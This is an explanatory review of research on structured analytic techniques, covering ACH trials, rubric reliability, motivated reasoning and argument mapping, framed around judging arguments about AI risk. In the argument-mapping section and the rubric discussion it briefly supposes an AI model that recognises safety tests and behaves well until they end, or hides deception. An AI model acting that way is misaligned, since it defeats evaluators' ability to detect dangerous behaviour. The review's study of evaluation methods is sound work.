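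Both groups showed a strong unpacking effect. Two of the four tribes were friendly and two were hostile. When the analysts judged only whether the captive was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities summed to nearly 100%. When they judged the four tribes separately, the total rose to 154% in the group without ACH and 177% in the group with it. The difference between the groups was again not statistically significant.

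ACH did not improve analysts' rankings of the hypotheses either. This matters because a defender of ACH could reply that the method is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, and about a third of each group chose the right tribe.

ACH did have one large benefit, which was that analysts judged the usefulness of the evidence more accurately. They rated how useful each fact was for identifying the captive's tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each fact would improve the chance of choosing correctly. The correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. A matrix could well have this effect, because an analyst who rates one fact against all four tribes can see when it fits them all equally well.

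### Why better ratings did not lead to better probabilities

Among analysts who did not use ACH, those who were better at judging which facts were useful also gave more accurate probabilities (the quality of their usefulness ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with their error). For ACH users the correlation was only −0.10, so what they had learned about the evidence did little to improve their final answers.

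Dhami and colleagues read the analysts' written work and found that only 5 of the 25 ACH users had followed the rule to ignore supporting evidence. Nineteen had added up the evidence both for and against each tribe, much as the untrained analysts did. They avoided the rule's main flaw, but their probabilities were no better, so the rule alone probably doesn't explain why ACH failed to help.

Ignoring the population shares is a more likely cause. ACH has no step for considering them, and only three of its users took them into account, compared with 13 of the other analysts. Someone who read all 12 traits perfectly but ignored the shares would give Acanda and Conda about 35% each, when the right figures are 8% and 46%.

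ACH also has no step that turns a column of ratings into a probability or checks that the probabilities sum to 100%. An analyst who thinks three tribes fit the captive fairly well can give each 60% without breaking the method's rules.

The ratings also lost information by reducing exact percentages to five categories. Twenty of the 25 ACH users had at least two tribes tied, compared with only three of the 16 untrained analysts whose rankings the researchers could check. Only one ACH user applied the rating scale in the same way throughout.

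Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach opposite verdicts if they use the scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five facts count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three score each fact against A as −1, for a total of −5. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B a total of −6 and so prefers A. One who saves −2 for extreme cases gives B −3 and prefers B. The third uses −2 twice and −1 once, so B also totals −5 and the hypotheses tie.

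Supporters also value ACH because it leaves a record that other people can inspect. In the trial, every ACH user left a matrix, while only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts left enough working to compare with their conclusions. But nine ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, while all 16 untrained analysts reached conclusions that matched their working. Heuer allowed for such mismatches because he held that the analyst, not the matrix, should decide. A reviewer can use a mismatch to see where to start asking questions, but can't learn from the matrix why the analyst overruled it.

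Critics can fairly say that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is a good reply about weighing evidence, but it is less convincing about the first step, in which analysts look for hypotheses, because the trial supplied all four. The trial could not have detected a benefit like the one Ruth and Tomas got from their matrix, a third explanation that neither had considered.

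Most of the analysts ignored ACH's central rule, so a defender could also argue that they did not really use ACH. But they had just taken a course in it and had written instructions, so analysts at work are unlikely to follow it more faithfully. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier report of army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Official instructions for ACH also vary. The method in a UK Ministry of Defence handbook is to score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and then add up the scores, which counts the supporting evidence that Heuer's rule leaves out.

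### Correcting and averaging the analysts' answers

The researchers also tried to improve the probabilities after the analysts had finished, first by replacing each analyst's four figures with the closest set that summed to 100%. This correction reduced the mean absolute error of all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped ACH users more, because their totals were further from 100%, and made the two groups about equally accurate.

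Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts lowered the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just three analysts' probabilities. Giving extra weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help further.

These reductions are less impressive than they sound because the analysts' original answers were poor. The table compares those answers with random numbers and with two simple answers that require no analysis of the captive's traits.

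| Answer | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 0.26 |
| Analysts not using ACH | 0.21 |
| Random probabilities, corrected to sum to 100% | 0.21 |
| All analysts, corrected to sum to 100% | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.14 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| All analysts, corrected and averaged | 0.09 |

Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been slightly more accurate than the typical analyst, even after the correction. Copying the population shares from the question would have done almost as well as combining the work of all 50 analysts.

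Averaging reduces error partly because extreme answers cancel out, and it reduced the error of random numbers by about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which did not happen with random numbers. The analysts' answers therefore contained some information that was hard to see in any single answer.

The trial had only one problem and one set of correct answers, so the gains could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Correcting the total also assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete.

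### Tests with other people and less tidy evidence

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Participants playing analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and were not significantly more or less accurate than a control group's. The average of the participants' answers was more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew as more people were included. ACH users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse, perhaps because people copied the pattern of ratings from one row to the next.

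That experiment, like the UK trial, used precise statistics. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence of the kind intelligence officers often receive. It asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. A background check might say that a suspect was "likely" to be a street artist. Informants had official reliability codes, such as A1 (a completely reliable source with completely credible information) or F3 (a source of unknown reliability with possibly true information).

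Before seeing the cases, each participant said what probabilities these labels meant to them. Karvetski and Mandel then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should conclude. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, A1 to mean 95% and F3 to mean 55%. If the background check and an F3 informant point to a street artist but an A1 informant says the suspect is in a gang, this person should put the probability of gang membership at 84%. For that case, the probabilities participants had given for the labels implied an average answer of 71%. Their actual answers averaged 58%, after the researchers adjusted each person's two probabilities to sum to 100%.

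ACH did not correct this excessive caution. The two probabilities people gave added up to more than 100%, by 13 to 21 percentage points on average, and ACH had no significant effect on this excess or on whether people chose the explanation they had rated more probable. The six cases included three pairs with the same structure but the roles of gang member and street artist reversed, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers differed from mirror images by an average of 22 percentage points and the control group's by 18, a borderline significant difference.

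ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If someone thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should have no effect. Yet such claims affected the matrix ratings about 30% as much as completely reliable claims did. At that rate, three useless informants could almost cancel out one excellent informant. The control group did not fill in a matrix, so we can't tell whether it had the same weakness.

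This experiment could not measure accuracy, because the cases had no correct answers. Its participants were not analysts, and each case had only three items of evidence, whereas supporters recommend ACH for sorting through large amounts of material. But ACH did not help the experienced analysts in the USS Iowa experiment either, and they had 60 items to assess.

A 2019 experiment tested the version of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. ACH did not significantly reduce the number of people who showed confirmation bias or whose judgements depended on the order of the evidence. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on how credible people found the information.

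In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) taught some of 191 law students about ACH and gave the others general information about biases. The students read about a suspect in a criminal case and chose six questions from a list of 24, half of which would reveal incriminating information and half exonerating. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and thought the exonerating evidence more important. As neither group was biased towards guilt, the experiment could not show whether ACH reduces such a bias. The students taught ACH also failed to apply it properly, and only about a third of them said they had used the matrix.

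Simpler exercises have had better results. *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) describes a mock investigation by O'Brien in which people who had named a prime suspect became biased against that person. Asking them to list reasons why the suspect might be innocent removed the bias, but asking them to think of other possible culprits did not. In an experiment by Rassin, a pen-and-paper tool for assessing the evidence reduced bias more than reading about an alternative explanation did. Both results suggest that adding another hypothesis to a matrix won't help much unless the scorer looks for reasons to doubt the favoured one. Maegherman still considers the main elements of ACH promising and thinks it could be adapted for legal use.

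Brief training in probability may also help. In one experiment, 43 intelligence analysts had a lesson in solving problems with tree diagrams that divide a group of cases into smaller and smaller groups. Before the lesson, 53% of the analysts always chose the hypothesis they had given the higher probability, and afterwards 83% did. Their probabilities also became more coherent and closer to those given by Bayes' rule. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

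### Changing the layout or the order of the steps

Some of ACH's problems may come from the layout of its matrix. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a UK university judged two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence, with the ratings already filled in. Some saw the usual ACH matrix, with hypotheses in columns, while others saw hypotheses in rows or read the same information as text. The researchers designed one problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and people who also considered opposing evidence would choose B. Most of the group that saw hypotheses in rows chose B, but most of each other group chose A.

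Putting each hypothesis in its own row makes it easier to read all the evidence about that hypothesis together, which an analyst has to do to reach a verdict. In the UK trial, ACH users compared hypotheses well on a single fact but combined the facts badly, so this layout might help. But the layout result comes from a single problem, and the participants did not carry out the full ACH procedure.

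The same researchers gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets similar problems in the usual ACH layout, without asking them to follow ACH. About 66% weighed evidence both for and against the hypotheses, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on opposing evidence. If other analysts are similar, the bias that ACH was meant to correct is less common among them than Heuer feared.

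The researchers also changed how credible some of the evidence was, to see whether people would change their answers. Nearly all of those who weighed both supporting and opposing evidence changed their answers, but only three of the nine who relied on opposing evidence alone, as ACH recommends, did so. Nine people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't support the recommendation.

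A further experiment, funded by IARPA, tested whether a fixed order of steps was part of the problem. American graduates recruited online worked through problems unaided, with a typical fixed-order structured technique, or with TRACE, a more flexible one. Those using TRACE produced the best reasoning.

The researchers scored the quality of the participants' reasoning, not the accuracy of their conclusions. Heuer had argued in a 2009 lecture that this was a fairer way to judge ACH, because the accuracy of a judgement depends on what is known at the time and on circumstances that later change. He was right that a good analyst can be unlucky, but averaging over many questions removes much of the effect of luck. A higher score for reasoning also doesn't show by itself that the conclusions were more accurate.

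*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* reports an even larger gain in the quality of reasoning. Groups of professional analysts used an online platform to discuss problems and write reports with a technique called Contending Analyses. Their reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher than those the analysts produced with their organisations' usual methods. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen report from the platform would beat one written in the usual way about five times out of six. But the platform combined new software, group work and a structured technique, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the technique contributed. Measuring that would require giving similar groups the same software with and without Contending Analyses.

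## Experiments on rating by criteria: agreement between raters and the influence of prior belief

Scores for the quality of reasoning are of little use if they depend mainly on who does the marking. Researchers tested how much the rater affects scores under the rubric that ODNI's evaluators apply to intelligence reports. The 15 raters had experience of marking essays and had completed, or were studying for, a research degree in the arts or humanities. They marked 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, written by people who had worked alone or in teams, including some junior intelligence analysts.

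The raters spent two hours marking sample reports, comparing their marks and agreeing on what each criterion meant. By the end they seemed to understand the rubric in the same way. They then marked all 64 reports over four working days without discussing them.

Even after this training, the ICC for a single rater was only 0.37, which counts as poor. If two such raters were equally strict and their marks followed a normal distribution, they would agree on which of two randomly chosen reports was better about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ICC was 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Two separate panels of 15 would agree on the better report about 85% of the time.

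Most of this improvement comes from averaging. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k similar raters should have an ICC of about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.366 and 15 raters, this gives 0.90, which is what the researchers found.

Averaging cancels only errors that differ between raters. If all 15 raters liked the same conclusion and gave two extra points to any report that reached it, the average for those reports would also be two points too high. The ICC might even rise, because the raters would agree on which reports got the extra points. A panel of people with the same view of AI risk could therefore produce very reliable scores that mostly reflected that view.

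The raters could not consistently apply one criterion, whether a report made effective use of visual information. When the researchers dropped it, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Keeping it and doubling the panel to six would have raised the ICC to 0.77. An organisation that wants more consistent scores might therefore look for the criterion its raters apply least consistently before hiring more raters.

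The raters had other complaints. Some thought they had to give marks for headings that separated facts from assumptions, even when the writer had separated them badly. One recalled a report that scored very well without answering the question. Writers could lose marks for explaining a probability wrongly but not for leaving it unexplained. The rubric also had no weights for the criteria, and the researchers suspected that raters were applying their own.

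The experiment did not examine whether reports with high marks reached the right answers. Even the criterion "makes accurate judgments and assessments" was scored on a scale from "unclear" through "conditioned" to "unconditioned", so a clear and confident mistake could earn full marks. The problems were also simpler than real ones, because each came with all the information needed to solve it. ODNI's own evaluators may be more consistent than newcomers, but they have harder reports to mark.

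### Scoring the parts or judging the whole

A rubric might still be worth using if adding up separate scores gave better answers than an overall impression. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by comparing two ways of predicting what people will do. In clinical prediction, an expert judges a person from the available information. In mechanical prediction, a fixed formula combines the same information. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that the formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

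*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions made by formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16%. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' experience made no consistent difference, and they did worse relative to the formula when they had information from an interview.

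The formula can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that giving every criterion the same weight often works about as well as calculating the best weights. One of his examples was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of three items from the application file correlated with the teachers' ratings at 0.48.

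Equal weights do well because different sets of sensible weights tend to put cases in much the same order. If one person scores applicants on three unrelated criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and another weights the criteria equally, their totals have a correlation of 0.93. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.98, and a committee could use either set of weights and admit nearly the same people.

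This is less reassuring for someone scoring a single claim. Even with a correlation of 0.98 across hundreds of applicants, the results for a few still depend on the weights, and a disputed claim is likely to resemble those cases.

More importantly, nearly all this evidence comes from settings with many past outcomes. Oregon could find out how its students had done, so researchers could learn which items in the file to count and whether a high value was a good or a bad sign. Raters who use equal weights don't need to know exactly how much each criterion matters, but they still need to know which criteria to count and in which direction. Ruth and Tomas disagree about whether the absence of suspicious written reasoning is evidence against deception at all, and they have no records of several hundred models, known to be deceptive or honest, to check it against.

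Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony tried to carry the lessons of this research over to decisions that have no such file. They described their method, the mediating assessments protocol, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. It has three rules:

1. Decide in advance on a handful of key questions to assess.
2. Assess each question separately and on the facts, without letting the answer to one affect another.
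3. Discuss the overall decision only after finishing all the assessments, unless a fact emerges that settles the matter by itself.

A board considering buying a company, for example, would rate the likely savings, the hidden debts and the quality of the managers one at a time. Nobody would say whether the purchase was a good idea until all the ratings were on display. This is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the other ratings. Otherwise, an investor who has just seen an impressive product may also rate the founders' management skills too highly.

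The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli army in 1956. The interviewers' overall impressions had predicted recruits' performance poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had. Interviewers also gave an intuitive rating after scoring the traits. This rating was useful too, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

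Kahneman and his co-authors therefore kept intuition as the last step of the protocol. They also advised against fixed weights, partly because executives dislike having a formula make their decisions. These choices may make executives more likely to adopt the protocol, but they give up the part of mechanical prediction that has the strongest evidence. A decision-maker can score every question carefully and then choose what they wanted all along, much as some ACH users in the UK trial overruled their own matrices.

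The protocol has not yet been properly tested. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it told MIT Sloan Management Review that it saved time and had led to several distinctly better investments, but measuring its effect on returns would take years. The best evidence for it comes from dozens of studies of job interviews, which have found that a structured format leads to more accurate decisions. It is still unclear whether evaluating an acquisition, or a claim about AI, is similar enough to evaluating a job candidate for the benefit to carry over.

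The rubric's raters used the same scale differently from one another, as did the users of ACH. One of the firm's practices addresses this problem. The investors compare a founder with a list of founders they already know and ask which of them she most resembles in, say, technical skill, instead of calling her "strong" or giving her a B. A rater of AI evidence could similarly ask whether a new experiment is as convincing as a particular well-known one. This would give the points on the scale a shared meaning, though it wouldn't help people who disagreed about the well-known experiment.

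### How prior belief changes the marks

Separate assessments keep one mark from influencing another, but all the marks may still lean towards the rater's prior belief. In the classic experiment, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not.

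The two studies also used different methods. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain the findings. After reading the details and some criticisms, the students rated how well each study was done and how convincing it was, both on a scale from −8 to 8.

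Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table gives the average marks from both experiments.

| Mark | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Well conducted: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
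| Convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both experiments, each side gave higher marks to the study that agreed with it. Suppose that a scoring sheet took each student's marks for how convincing the studies were and subtracted one from the other. In 1979 the supporters' sheet would have favoured deterrence by 3.2 points and the opponents' sheet would have favoured the other side by 2.2, although everyone had read the same two studies. (The same thing happened on a smaller scale when people rated evidence about the USS Iowa, with or without ACH.)

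Some of this difference may be reasonable, but adding the marks to each student's prior would count the prior twice.

The 1979 paper is better known for its second finding, that reading mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. This finding has held up less well. Guess and Coppock got the same pattern when they used the original method, but they point out that every student saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. The students also judged for themselves how much they had changed. When other researchers measured people's attitudes before and after, none found that the sides had moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation occurs after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

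A better test is to assign people different evidence at random. Guess and Coppock did this in three experiments, with about 2,100 people on gun control, 1,200 on the minimum wage and 700 on capital punishment. They estimated 24 effects, separately for people who began on different sides, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Eleven were statistically significant. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected eight details, including some participant numbers, without changing any conclusion.

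The capital punishment experiment used updated versions of the 1979 materials. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence ended up about one point higher among people who read two studies finding deterrence than among people who read two studies finding the opposite. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself changed less, by an estimated 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This smaller change is not necessarily irrational, since a person can oppose executions on moral grounds whether or not they deter murder.

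People can therefore give an unwelcome study a low score and still learn from it. This is a particular problem for rubrics because they collect scores, which seem to be more biased than changes in belief. A group that scores arguments would benefit from also recording each person's probability before and after reading them. If Tomas gives an experiment 2 out of 10 but moves from 20% to 35% after reading it, his change of mind may be a better guide to the experiment's strength than his score.

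Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) also found that most people respond to evidence. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, they analysed answers from 6,181 Americans in two studies. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, then rated each statement again after reading a short piece of evidence for it. One statement was that the U.S. economy performs better under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Depending on the topic, 54 to 68% of people raised their rating and 11 to 25% lowered it. Average increases were about 13 to 20 points.

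Political views made very little difference to how far people moved. Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals, and people with extreme views slightly less than moderates, but a typical difference in ideology or extremity went with a difference of no more than 1.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This suggests that committed people can be moved. However, the evidence always supported the statement and no comparison group read nothing, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Being easily moved also doesn't show good judgement. In the first study, the evidence was often just a sentence attributing the finding to a university, and a careful reader might have been right to give it little weight.

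People may also be more stubborn about the issues they care about most. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers asked participants for their most deeply held political positions and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against those positions. Participants became more convinced of their original views, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. AI risk is a core issue for some people who score arguments about it, so the tone of the arguments could affect the scores they give.

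### Are people who are good with numbers less biased?

In an experiment reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) found that people who were more skilled with numbers were more affected by what they wanted to believe. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) and then a small table of results to interpret. The table was about a skin cream for some people and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

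*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. At a glance, gun control looks harmful because crime rose in more of the cities that had it, but there were more of those cities to begin with. Kahan and his colleagues switched the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

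59% of people got the task wrong. Highly numerate people did better on the skin cream version whatever the result, but on the handgun ban version they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it suited the other. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues explained that skilled people accepted their first impression when they liked it and did the arithmetic when they didn't. Checking arguments in the same one-sided way can produce a biased total even when each criticism is accurate.

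However, the estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 4 to 36. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six independent teams that later failed to reproduce the finding, three that had mixed results and one, in Australia, that reproduced it. One of the six teams that failed, Maguire, Persson and colleagues, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022). Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them.

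Kahan did not accept that such studies were true replications. In a letter published on Gelman's statistics blog (Gelman, 2018, *Dan Kahan tells this story*), Kahan complained that one of them differed from his own study in its number of participants and in how widely they varied in numeracy and ideology. The objection was fair, because a small group of similar people may contain too few highly numerate partisans to show the effect.

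Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own experiment to meet it. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original, and consulted one of the original researchers, who agreed that the sample was suitable. They kept the same numbers in the table but used five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Numeracy helped people by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, which is the reverse of Kahan's pattern. (With only a fifth of the sample on that topic, the reversal may be due to chance.)

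The simpler bias still appeared. Across all topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their side, and the difference was still about 8 points after adjusting for their prior beliefs about the topic. The table had a single correct answer that anyone could work out with a calculator. Raters of an argument about AI usually have much more room for interpretation, so there is no reason to expect their politics or loyalties to matter less. But skill does seem to help, and the idea that expertise makes bias worse is not a good reason to distrust expert raters.

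### When criteria constrained the rater

Some experiments have reduced this kind of bias. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other had more formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever credentials the man had, though they did not rate him as better educated or more streetwise than a woman with the same record. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants favoured the woman in the same way.

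The bias was therefore in how much importance people gave each criterion, so a reviewer who checked only the marks would have missed it. When participants had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared. The ODNI rubric, which gave no weights, and the mediating assessments protocol, which advises against them, both leave scorers free to shift the importance of each criterion to suit the side they prefer. Equal weights would prevent this, with little downside when there are many cases to rank. They might be a poor choice for a single claim, but a scorer who writes down any set of weights before looking at the evidence can't adjust them later to favour one side.

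Fixing the criteria does not stop a rater from giving marks that are too generous. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried a simple mental exercise to address this problem in *Considering the opposite*. They suspected that people are biased because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this idea in two experiments with 150 participants, looking at how people evaluate evidence about social issues and check their impressions of someone's personality.

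In the first experiment, some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible when reading the capital punishment studies. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same mark if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first, both here and in the personality experiment, probably because people who want to be fair already think they are, and the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

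The exercise depends on an honest answer, so it would be safer to have someone else mark a description of a study's method before learning the result. The result could not then influence the mark, but this would work only for criteria that do not depend on the result, such as sample size or whether there was a control group.

Hiding the relevant facts is harder when people choose criteria for a debate they know well. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did not know which criterion would favour which candidate. People who have argued about AI risk for years can usually tell whether a proposed criterion will help their side, so they could settle every criterion in advance and still choose ones that favour their conclusion.

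Bowes and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having the opponents choose the measure together. Their team included researchers who had published evidence for each of three rival theories about politics and rigid thinking. They listed 44 measures of rigidity, and each rival checked them for flaws and hidden political bias. The only measure they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence. The rivals then picked pairs of statements that they all considered fair and left the analysis to a colleague who had not taken a side. But they did not agree in advance on how large an effect would have to be to matter, so they had to interpret the results together after seeing them.

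## Classroom and platform studies of argument mapping

People have to agree on what an argument claims before they can score it, and prose often leaves that unclear. Supporters of argument mapping hope that drawing the argument's structure will make the claim clear before scoring begins.

### How to build a map

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical set of conventions for argument maps. The basic unit is a claim, written as a single sentence in a box. A reason is one or more claims that support another claim. Claims belong to the same reason if none of them gives any support without the others, and to separate reasons if each would support the conclusion alone. Objections follow the same rules but count against a claim. A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the writer left out.

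Take this short argument: "We can't rely on safety tests to catch a dangerous AI model. Models can often recognise a test, and testers have only a few days with each model. Admittedly, testers can disguise a test as ordinary work." A map of it has five claims:

- Conclusion (1): We can't rely on safety tests to catch a dangerous AI model.
  - Reason, which needs both of its premises:
    - (2) Models can often recognise a test.
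      - Objection (3): Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work.
    - (4, unstated) A dangerous model that recognised a test would behave well until it was over.
  - Separate reason:
    - (5) Testers have only a few days with each model.

In the prose, the word "and" makes claims 2 and 5 look like partners, but they have nothing to do with each other. The real partner of claim 2 is claim 4, which the writer never stated and which many people would dispute. The last sentence of the prose also reads like a concession about the whole argument. On the map it counts only against claim 2, so someone who accepts it still has to deal with the shortage of time. (Claim 5 needs an unstated premise too, that a few days are not enough.)

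Mistakes about an argument's structure can greatly change a verdict. Suppose a reader gives claim 2 a probability of 90%, and claim 4 a probability of 40% if claim 2 is true. The first reason needs both claims, so it has a 36% chance of holding. If the reader wrongly treated the claims as independent reasons, each sufficient alone, the chance that at least one held would be 94%. Cullen and colleagues list this confusion among their students' common errors.

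Lengbeyer (2014), in *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*, recommends argument mapping to intelligence analysts, using Iraq's nuclear activities around 2002 as an example. But he adds that its value depends on how it compares with rival methods, and few of the classroom studies make that comparison.

### What students gained

One of the better studies was at Princeton University between 2013 and 2017. Cullen and colleagues taught 105 first-year students in seven 12-week seminars of 15. The students mapped passages of professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", in groups of two or three, and made more maps as homework. The researchers also recruited 56 first-year students for comparison, looking mainly for those who had wanted a place in the seminar but had not got one. University rules prevented them from assigning students at random.

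Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. The seminar students averaged 2.6 more correct answers the second time, and the comparison group 0.5 more. The effect size (d) was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. If the gains follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen seminar student would improve more than a randomly chosen comparison student about 69% of the time.

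That effect size divides the seminar's advantage by the spread of students' gains. Dividing it by the spread of their scores before the course, which was wider, gives about 0.5. The seminar students also started 1.5 questions behind the others, which left them more room to improve. Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, which reduced the estimated benefit of the seminar from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

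The researchers then compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 by students in a large introductory philosophy course, who had done the same readings and written on the same topics. The grader did not know who had written each essay or what the study was about. On nine-point scales, the seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments, against 5.8 for the others. They also scored 1.4 points higher on both structure and accuracy. The overall effect size was 0.87, but the confidence interval was wide (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few seminar essays.

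These results show that the seminar students improved, but not that the diagrams were responsible. The course gave them at least ten hours of practice in analysing arguments each week. Three instructors circulated during class, helped with the homework and wrote detailed comments on every student's work. The comparison students took ordinary Princeton courses and had no special training in argument analysis. Equally intensive practice with written outlines might have worked just as well. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they published they were already running laboratory experiments that taught some people with diagrams and others with prose.

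Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course with mapping. He compared the result with figures from other reviews:

| Teaching | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| A semester of college in general | 0.11 |
| College teaching of critical thinking in general | 0.34 |
| Courses with argument mapping (26 studies) | 0.70 |
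| Intensive mapping courses (15 of the 26) | 0.85 |

Mapping courses therefore seem to have a benefit about 0.36 larger than other critical thinking courses. But the figures come from different students, teachers and tests, and many of the mapping studies are unpublished. Van Gelder, whose teaching project produced some of the results, says nobody had run a large randomised trial. Intensive courses had better results, but they also had more homework and more skilled instructors, so those results don't isolate the effect of the maps.

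The measured gains also depend on the test. Most of the earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues report that when students took both that test and LSAT questions, their gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. They suspect that flaws in the California test partly explain the difference. Its two forms are not equally difficult and share some identical or barely altered questions, so students may do better the second time partly because they remember the first. If the same ratio applied to van Gelder's average gain of 0.70, the gain on the LSAT would be about 0.23.

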